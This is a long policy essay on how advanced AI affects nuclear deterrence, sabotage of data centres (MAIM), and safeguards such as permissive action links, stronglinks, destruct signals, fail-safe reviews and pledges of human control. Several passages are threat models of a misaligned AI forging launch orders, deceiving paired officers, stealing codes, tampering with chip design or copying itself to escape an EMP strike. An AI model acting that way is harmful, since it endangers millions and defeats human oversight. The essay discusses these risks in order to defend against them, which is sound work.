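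Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Warheads travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that shooting down a single North Korean Hwasong-18 from space while its engines were still burning would take more than 1,600 interceptors. So many are needed because satellites keep moving, and most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the world when the missile was launched.

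Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

An attack on command systems would probably only delay retaliation while the attacker destroyed the weapons by other means. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so the most plausible attack is through computer networks.

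But a country could combine these methods. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 300 missiles, 15 would remain, and a defence that stopped 80 per cent of those would let three through. Many academics do not regard this as a victory, since three missiles could still destroy several cities. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that weapons able to limit the damage are worth having. AI is much more likely to give a country this partial ability than the ability to carry out a perfect first strike. Whether that would tempt a leader to attack depends on how much the leader is willing to lose.

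### Whether deterrence survives or only buys time

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, because a state that feels threatened can respond, often with simpler technology than the attacker needs. They also doubt that a leader would trust an AI enough to attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI knows where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that nobody could test. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly for political and moral reasons that could still restrain a country with superior AI.

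Their main exception is that if AI improves faster than a rival can hide its launchers or update its doctrine, the rival could be vulnerable for a time. American submarine hunters had something like this advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But the Americans never came close to being able to destroy all of the submarines. Even in a very fast AI takeoff, armed forces would need time to build, test and learn to use whatever the AI invented.

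*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts much of this but concludes that nuclear weapons only give countries more time. Its author expects China to use that time well, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has a larger arsenal but, in the author's view, almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to dominate. The leading countries could leave these states' weapons in place and make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, until the weaker state collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles intact.

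North Korea is a difficult case for this view. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic power and still can't make it do much it doesn't want to do. Soviet leaders were more exposed because they had an empire to hold together and had promised their people prosperity. On both views, no sensible government would be confident enough to launch a surprise first strike. They differ more over what happens to a nuclear state that falls steadily behind.

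The view that nuclear weapons only buy time is more worrying when it comes to the risk of nuclear war. If a state expects to become helpless in ten years, it has a reason to force a confrontation now, while its missiles still work. It could be more patient if it expected its weapons to protect it indefinitely.

States could also make war more likely by trying to protect their deterrents. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country worried about drones assassinating its president might give more people the power to order a launch. It might also build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message. A weaker state could threaten to set off its whole stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each of these would deter an attacker but make accidental war more likely. So would less dramatic steps that Winter-Levy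 describes, such as driving missile lorries faster or cutting back radio contact to avoid interception.

Goldstein and Salib expect more wars in places where no nuclear power's survival is at stake, because a country with AGI could win them easily. They don't think this would necessarily make a general nuclear war much more likely, as long as that country left other nuclear states alone. The danger would be misjudging which places a rival considered vital.

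Fearon thinks that if AI leads to a first strike, it is more likely to happen in a severe crisis than after calm planning. Each side would fear that the other was about to fire, and better tools for finding missiles would make waiting seem more dangerous. He adds that widespread hacking could slightly offset this danger by making both sides more cautious, because a general who suspects that enemy hackers are inside his systems has less confidence that a complicated attack will work.

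### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear of a rival's superintelligence could hold both sides back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction. If one country raced ahead, its rivals would sabotage its data centres before it could finish. Since every country would know this, none would race, and the great powers would develop AI slowly enough to do it safely. The three men expect states to behave this way by default, and they also think governments should strengthen the arrangement.

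Delaney takes China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader for simplicity, though he thinks Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI. He arranges the possible attacks by severity, drawing on the original proposal and his own additions:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables or damage power connections
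3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
5. nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure with tactical weapons
6. nuclear explosions at high altitude that damage electronics across the country

States already carry out cyberattacks on each other in peacetime. By the fourth step, China would be bombing the territory of a nuclear power. The last two steps would start a nuclear war, even though no AI had the goal of causing one.

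The comparison with mutually assured destruction is misleading. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, and everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MAIM might require a state to attack first, to stop research that advances a little every week. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its data centres in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. He replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire. China could also start with cyberattacks to show how seriously it took the matter, leaving time to negotiate before anyone used missiles. This reply is reasonable if AI improves over years, but if the decisive advance took a few weeks, China might feel that it had to skip cyberattacks and negotiation.

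Sabotage might also fail because the United States could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney answers that AI computing is still concentrated in a few large places and that moving it would take long enough for China to catch up. China might also plant malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had. American commanders would hesitate to use the model for anything important, and the United States would lose much of the advantage it was racing for.

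Delaney gives rough odds for the main steps in the argument. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

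0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Most confrontations of that kind might still stop short of nuclear weapons, but it is a large probability for an arrangement meant to keep the peace. All these numbers are one writer's guesses. They also treat the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back hard.

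Delaney observes that someone who wanted MAIM to work should build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that a rival could destroy them without killing many people. They should also stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker security would also help thieves and terrorists, and perhaps an AI trying to escape. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience could reduce the danger of sabotage, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to stop a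 reckless project.

Mueller adds in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks. It is obvious who launched a missile strike, but a fire at a power station might be sabotage or an accident. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### Accepting nuclear risk to stop an AI

Some people would accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent dangerous AI from being developed. In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. He wrote that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of one. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, but airstrikes on a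 nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war.

Whether risking nuclear war to enforce a ban on AI makes sense depends on how dangerous AI is and how well the ban would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcement carries a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, an expected loss of 250 million lives. If it also lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by five percentage points, it saves an expected 400 million. If it lowers that chance by only one point, it saves an expected 80 million and does more harm than good. Counting future generations strengthens Yudkowsky's case, because a nuclear war, unlike extinction, would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

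Fearon describes nearly the same conclusion but treats it as a warning about the reasoning that leads to it. He writes that if we may imagine an AI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research immediately, by force if necessary. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. That is sensible advice for judging a particular threat, such as a disarming strike, but it is less helpful against Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can know a superintelligence's limits in advance. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AIs that are themselves a threat to security.

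A nuclear war might also fail to prevent the catastrophe it was meant to stop. It would destroy many data centres and chip factories, but survivors would keep most of the knowledge needed to rebuild them and might rush to develop military AI.

Governments might consider using nuclear weapons directly if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer examines this in his RAND paper on electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. He concludes that such an attack could work only if four things were true:

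- The pulse would damage enough of the hardware the AI needed.
- The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting.
- Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

On the second condition, he estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse. The United States has many more warheads than that, though not necessarily of the right design. It could not set them all off at once, because the upper atmosphere takes time to recover after each explosion. An AI might use the gaps to protect itself or copy its files.

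Delaney thinks a few high-altitude explosions could set American AI back by years, while Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 would be needed for the contiguous United States. These views may be compatible, because Vermeer's figure is for a pulse strong enough to threaten electronics directly, and a few explosions might still black out much of the country by damaging the grid. A blackout could be enough to delay a rival's research programme, but it would be much less useful against an AI with its own generators and shielded robots, and the people fighting that AI would lose their electricity too.

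The most serious problem is retaliation. Vermeer warns that American missiles launched to explode high above other countries would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Allies as well as enemies might fire back. Washington would have to convince Moscow and Beijing that its target was the AI, and it might have to do so over networks the AI had already entered. Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI, but found neither reliable. He urges governments to plan together before any such crisis begins.

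## Technical safeguards on weapons and command systems

Governments have been trying since the 1950s to prevent the accidental or unauthorised use of their own nuclear weapons. American engineers follow what insiders call the always/never rule: a weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and must never explode at any other time. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, treats reliability, which depends on what has to work, as a separate problem from safety, which depends on how things fail.

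The two aims conflict because a lock that keeps out an intruder may also keep out the president. Suppose an order has to pass several independent locks, each of which opens for 99 per cent of genuine orders and 10 per cent of forged ones. With three locks, the chances of getting through are

genuine: 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, forged: 0.1³ = 0.001.

Going from one lock to three reduces reliability by two percentage points and makes a forger a hundred times less likely to succeed. But the locks might not fail independently in a war. If the codes come from Washington and a surprise attack destroys the city, every lock stays shut. Commanders plan for that case, so they resist locks even when the calculated loss of reliability is small.

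In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) complained that the United States spent almost nothing on stopping unauthorised launches compared with what it spent on ensuring authorised ones worked. The United States began putting code locks on its weapons overseas only in the 1960s, when it already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons.

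### Preventing an accidental explosion

In a warhead, ordinary explosive surrounds a plutonium core and must compress it evenly from all sides to start a nuclear explosion. If a bullet or a fire sets off the explosive at a single point, it compresses the core unevenly and little or no nuclear reaction follows. American rules allow at most a one in a million chance that such an accident produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. An AI could not hack this protection, because it comes from the shape and materials of the warhead.

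Engineers keep stray electricity away from the detonators by enclosing the critical circuits in a barrier with two switches, called stronglinks. Each switch closes the circuit only after receiving its own pattern of electrical pulses. A person has to enter one pattern, which the weapon does not store, to show that the detonation is intended. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's expected flight conditions, such as the acceleration of a missile. The weapon also needs a part called a weaklink to detonate. The weaklink fails at a lower temperature than the stronglinks, so a fire disables the weapon before the heat can damage them.

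Until someone sends the arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a serious accident such as a plane crash. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024) estimates the American stockpile at 3,708 warheads. For the whole stockpile, the first limit therefore allows at most about a one in 270,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions over the warheads' lifetimes.

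These odds apply to accidents, not sabotage. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) explains that engineers choose signal patterns that an accident, such as a lightning strike, is very unlikely to reproduce. An intruder who had stolen the right pattern could still send it. The flight sensors would stop an AI from setting off warheads in their silos, but not an AI that could launch the missiles, because a real flight satisfies the sensors regardless of who ordered it.

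Safety features can also reduce a weapon's performance. Explosives that resist heat and shock are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones, so some American warheads do not use them.

### Locks, codes and pairs of people

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming without the correct code. The earliest locks were mechanical, and electronic ones have increasingly replaced them since the 1960s. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the weapon needs two different codes at about the same time, so that no one person can arm it. Surf Wiki's *Permissive action link* describes newer versions that encrypt settings the warhead needs to explode properly, so a warhead with its lock cut out would not work as designed. Some American weapons also destroy their own key parts when they detect tampering.

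Greater intelligence does not help anyone guess a random code, and a lock that allows only a few attempts prevents an attacker from trying every combination, so a capable AI would have to steal the codes or get the people who hold them to use them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) states that such devices are meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and delay is useful only if soldiers can recapture the weapon in time.

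The US Navy resisted these locks for decades, arguing that they were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. By 1990 it was the only American service without them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). After an official review in 1992, the Navy added coded devices to its missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The submarines have remained the most trusted part of the American deterrent, which suggests that the Navy had overstated how much the locks would weaken it.

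The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong action by the other. The rule works well against one disloyal or confused person, but less well against an AI that deceives both people with the same forged order, because the second person adds little protection if both are reading the same screen.

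France applies a similar idea to whole organisations by separating the chain responsible for carrying out a nuclear order from the chain responsible for the weapons' security (Berghofer, 2025, *Guarding the unthinkable*).

The United States publishes far more about its safeguards than other states do. Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from brief official statements and researchers' estimates:

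| Country | Crew needs a code from outside | Warheads kept apart from missiles or aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Not on missiles; bombers do not normally carry theirs |
| Russia | Reportedly | Not on long-range missiles; most shorter-range weapons are in storage |
| United Kingdom | No | Not on the submarine on patrol |
| France | Reportedly | Not on submarines on patrol |
| China | Not publicly confirmed | Many, but fewer than before |
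| India | Not publicly confirmed | Traditionally, though this may be changing |
| Pakistan | Officials say so | Probably, in peacetime |
| Israel | Unknown | Unknown |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unknown |

### Protecting the command system

Engineers can't seal off a command system as they can a warhead, because it has to receive warnings and send orders. The usual compromise is to keep it off public networks, but this isolation can fail. In the Stuxnet attack on Iran, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, malicious software reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant, probably on a portable drive, and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Isolation still made the attack much harder, because the attackers had to plan in advance what the software would do once it was inside, and an AI would face the same difficulty.

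Old hardware offers some protection too. Part of the American nuclear command network used computers from the 1970s and eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Such machines do few things, so engineers can understand them thoroughly, and modern malware won't run on them. But spare parts and specialists become scarce, and the designers did not have today's attackers in mind.

Simple equipment is also safe only if its owner knows who built it. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, used pagers partly because phones are easy to track. Israeli agents hid explosives in thousands of those pagers before delivery and detonated them in 2024. Shaw and colleagues cite this as an attack that required deep access to a commercial supply chain. The American nuclear programme reduces the danger by making many of its specialised chips at Sandia, a government laboratory in New Mexico. This removes some outside suppliers,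 but the chips may still be designed with outside software, which may include AI. Inspectors would have to check the design software as well as the chips to prevent a misaligned AI from tampering with them.

The strongest check on critical software is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. In a later Pentagon-funded test, hackers who started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break into the rest. If the proof and its assumptions are right, even a superintelligent attacker can't make the program violate its specification. But if the specification requires the program to accept every order with valid codes, it will also accept orders sent with stolen codes.

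Independent sensors also need independent software, because a flaw in a single AI model that interpreted both satellite and radar data could produce false alarms from both.

The weaknesses that AI found in internet cryptography in 2026 have made the move to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. Post-quantum algorithms rely on mathematical problems that even quantum computers are not expected to solve quickly, and the United States published its first standards for them in 2024. Researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in them than in the older algorithms, and an AI might find some. Designers can reduce this risk by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

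Frankel suggests using a much older method, the one-time pad, to send secret codes to and from missile fields. The sender and receiver hold copies of the same random key. The sender compares the code with the key digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the message is 010011. The receiver compares the message with the key the same way to recover 011010. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the code from the message, because each of the 64 possible six-digit codes would produce the same message with some key. As long as the key is random, secret and never reused, no advance in mathematics can reveal the code. An AI would have to steal the key, so the security depends on couriers, safes and staff.

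### American modernisation

The United States is replacing every type of missile, submarine and bomber that carries its nuclear weapons, along with much of the command system. Shaw and colleagues estimate that the whole programme will cost between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion over the coming decades. The new land-based missile, Sentinel, is running late and far over budget. Defense Daily reported that members of a House committee were already worried in 2021 about the age and complexity of the command network, and about new systems arriving while old ones were still in use. Old and new systems will operate together for years, and engineers will have to secure both and the connections between them.

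According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Shaw and colleagues complain that the programme mostly reproduces a Cold War design and want more innovation. They are right that the old design did not anticipate cheap drones or commercial data about missile crews, but engineers have had decades to learn how it fails.

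### Destroying a missile after launch

Missiles on test flights carry a device that lets a safety officer destroy them by radio if they go off course, but operational American nuclear missiles do not. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon they launched by accident. The United States still has no known way of doing so.

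Frankel proposed a system that could destroy a missile after launch. Radars and satellites would detect the launch, and the people authorized to order a launch would decide whether it was genuine. If they decided it was not, a satellite would relay a coded signal that made the missile destroy itself, and the government would warn the target country.

Destroying a missile after launch is difficult to time. An American missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and its engines burn for only the first five. The best time to destroy it would be during those five minutes, before it appeared on Russian radar, but officials would have little time to find out what had happened. Later in the flight, Russia could see the missile and would want proof that the warhead was gone. Frankel worried that a country could fake a conventional explosion, so he considered setting off the warhead in space at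 very low power, since other countries could detect the X-rays.

The main military objection is that an enemy could steal the signal and use it to destroy missiles that the president had meant to launch. Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, warned that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons, and the Air Force and Navy were still making this argument in 1990. Frankel replied that guessing the code would be hopeless. With a code of 32 binary digits and 100 attempts, the chance of success is

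100 ÷ 2³² ≈ 0.00000002,

or about one in 43 million. Theft is the greater danger, so he suggested splitting the codes between several sites. A president who had irrevocably decided to attack could also send a separate code that switched off the destruct mechanism for good. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea, mainly because it added complexity, but some preferred it to locks, since it would not stop them from firing.

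John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, a technology executive, revived the proposal in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024). They argue that modern encryption resolves the old concern about sabotage, and they want the Sentinel missile to have a one-way radio link that could receive only an abort order.

A destruct mechanism could also make people less careful. The campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb fears that it would encourage complacency among launch crews. A president might also fire on a doubtful warning, believing there would be time to reconsider. Frankel thought those extra 20 minutes would make the threat to launch on warning more credible and so strengthen deterrence. But if 400 missiles took off and the signal destroyed 99 per cent of them, four would still reach their targets.

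The destruct mechanism's value against an AI depends on which secrets the AI has stolen. If the AI could forge a launch order but not interfere with the destruct signal, officials might still prevent the war. But an AI that had reached the top of the command system might also have the code that switches the mechanism off. The mechanism would also give the AI a new target, because stolen destruct codes might let it destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight without defeating all the backups. The proposal is therefore more convincing as protection against a rogue crew or a technical fault than against a capable AI.

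### Barriers that take hours to remove

Some safeguards are physical and don't depend on a secret code. Engineers could store warheads separately, remove a part from each missile's guidance system, or fit a safety switch that only a crew inside the silo can reset. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles in silos. If 20 crews each needed two hours per silo, making all the missiles ready would take 40 hours. An AI would have to keep a forged order believable for almost two days, while hundreds of people had time to question it.

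The military objection to keeping missiles unready for launch is that they could not be fired in time to escape a surprise attack. A writer for the Arms Control Association complains that Strategic Command has put covering every assigned target, however minor, ahead of avoiding a mistaken launch. A better objection is that each side might rush to make its missiles ready in a crisis and take the other's preparations as a sign of attack. This danger matters less for a country whose submarines can retaliate anyway, since it has less need to hurry.

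Automatic barriers could block orders that come from a machine. One existing device, the data diode, has a transmitter at one end of a cable and only a receiver at the other, so information can physically travel in just one direction. An AI that analysed warnings could receive sensor data through a data diode but couldn't send anything back to the sensors. Engineers could also require a hand-operated switch at each step of a launch, or a monitor that froze the whole system when it detected tampering.

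An enemy could trigger the freeze just before attacking, so commanders could object to the monitor for the same reason Power objected to destruct signals. Diodes and hand-operated switches are less vulnerable to this. But none of these devices would stop a person whom an AI had deceived into operating the switch.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways a country's nuclear weapons and command systems could fail and lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Berghofer traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force plan under which bombers would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a further order.

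Senator Sam Nunn called for a review of nuclear safeguards in 1990, and a committee chaired by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick reported in 1992. According to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), the committee approved more than 50 safety steps, and one result was the coded devices on submarines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that Nunn co-founded, based its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) on the redacted version because much of the report is still secret. The committee considered five options for destroying missiles after launch, but the public record does not show which it favoured or whether the Pentagon acted on its advice.

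In a law passed in December 2021, Congress ordered a second review, covering the weapons, the command and communications systems, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. The reviewers finished in 2024. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress received a briefing, but Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that it had not. NTI is probably better informed, because it worked with Congress on the requirement. As of October 2025, the Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings or how it would act on them.

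No other country is known to have carried out a comprehensive review of this kind. Britain has a group that audits the weak points of its deterrent, but the government publishes little about the group's work. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops on the subject in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain.

In February 2026, 75 senior figures, including a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army, called on every nuclear state to strengthen its safeguards. Their statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), points out that a country can do this alone, without a treaty or inspections. Most of the signatories had left office and could not commit their governments to doing so.

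In September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, argued in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that these reviews must now cover AI well beyond the launch decision. She lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as areas where AI could change how leaders interpret a warning or choose a response. A rule that keeps a human in charge is not a sufficient safeguard if the human relies on an AI's assessment or has no time to question it. She adds that advanced AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

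Williams also thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. The false report about a Chinese ship during the Iran war supports her argument for a wider review, because the error came from ordinary intelligence work rather than from a nuclear command post.

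Reviews would also have to happen much more often. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, while AI companies release new models several times a year. A reviewer who approved an intelligence tool in January might know little about the model it uses in June. One solution is to require a new check whenever the model changes, though this would slow down security updates.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't tell whether the Pentagon has carried out the 2024 recommendations, how well any state isolates its command networks, or whether Pakistan's locks work as its officials claim. Some of the secrecy is necessary, because a full list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But it also leaves the public relying on governments that have good reasons to sound confident. France's published defence code sets out the division between its two chains, so outsiders can read the rules,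 but they can't check whether the equipment and the people follow them.

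## Agreements, launch postures and smaller arsenals

Governments can also reduce nuclear risk without changing any equipment. They can promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, give leaders more time to make them, or own fewer weapons. Most of these steps require a rival to cooperate or the government to accept some military disadvantage.

### Promises to keep people in control

The United States first formally promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested a similar promise at the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials thought it was odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let a machine decide.

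On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked towards this for a couple of years. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call the statement an agreement, but that with China, getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting counts as a win.

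The joint sentence is narrower than the American promise, which also covers actions that inform the decision. If an AI detected an attack, estimated its size and drafted the president's options with no human involved, that would break the American promise but arguably not the joint one, as long as the president made the final choice.

In December 2024, Congress adopted a statement of policy, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The statement carries no penalty, and a later Congress could repeal it.

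A year later, the United States voted against a similar demand in the UN General Assembly. The non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear state voted for it. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

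Mennesson and Harjani (2026) set out the governments' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the opponents also wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their behaviour. The demand is also broader than anything Biden and Xi accepted, because it applies to whole command systems, not only the decision to launch.

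The American delegation's better-known complaint, about "centralized control over a critical technology", concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome in July 2026 for action against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. At a conference in early December, the states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend. Both appeals show how widely people accept the principle of human control, but neither commits any nuclear-armed state to it.

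The most recent promise is also the vaguest. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Unlike the 2024 sentence, this covers conventional operations. But Bessent's reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons or define "major" or "involved". Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

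In an essay for AI Frontiers, P. W. Singer gives the strongest reason to discount all these promises. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting an AI decide on a launch. That is probably true of most leaders in peacetime. A written promise could still matter later, if a leader who was losing a war wanted to automate retaliation and officials needed grounds to object. But it would only discourage leaders from handing the decision to an AI, and would not stop an AI from forging a launch order or deceiving a president.

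### When the human depends on the machine

A person can make the final decision and still add very little protection. In a hypothetical case, an officer who sees only an AI's summary of the warning data catches one in ten of its mistakes, while an officer who also has the raw data and time to study it catches nine in ten. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but the first lets through nine times as many mistakes.

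Reliance on AI could grow gradually, without anyone deciding to hand over control. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at MIT, describes how this might happen. An American president's nuclear options are now in a binder called the Black Book. Officials could put the same information on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software guess what the president was trying to find out, then let it recommend a course of action. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before. A promise about who makes the decision would permit all these steps.

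The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to interpreting large amounts of data at his command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He did not say AI had any part in launch decisions. But the people who make those decisions may already rely on information that AI has sorted, and automation bias makes them less likely to question it.

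Human control can also weaken after the first decision. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the individual targets. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but he thinks people might see benefits in such a system in 30 years. McGuire expects that once a nuclear war had started, AI would make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. The promises barely cover this stage, when a limited war might still become a general one.

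Long also suggests that a leader who distrusted every possible successor might want an AI copy of himself to decide after his death. The leader could claim that the decision was still his, although no living person would have made it.

Governments would struggle to check whether a rival was keeping its promise. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software their command systems use. Even if inspectors approved the software, they would not know whether it was changed afterwards. Vaddi points out that states closely guard how their armed forces use AI.

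Kimball wants the nuclear states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. But an auditor able to rule out a hidden automatic launch system would also learn enough to help an attacker, so no nuclear state is likely to admit a rival's inspectors.

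Each government could more easily set rules for itself. The Federation of American Scientists suggests strict limits on what decision-support tools may do, records that show who is accountable for each decision, and a new review before anyone moves a tool into more sensitive work. The last rule would apply to each of Long's steps from binder to adviser. It could reduce the risk even if rivals never learned of it, though it would not reassure them.

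### More time and more people

Changes to launch posture would reduce the danger of a bad decision whether or not AI had contributed to it:

| Measure | What would change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending launch under attack | Leaders would retaliate only after warheads had exploded | The United States and Russia keep the option, and China appears to be acquiring it |
| Lowering alert levels | Missiles would need hours or days of preparation | American bombers came off constant alert in 1991, but most land-based missiles can still leave within minutes |
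| No first use | A state would promise never to use nuclear weapons first | China promises this, and India does with exceptions |
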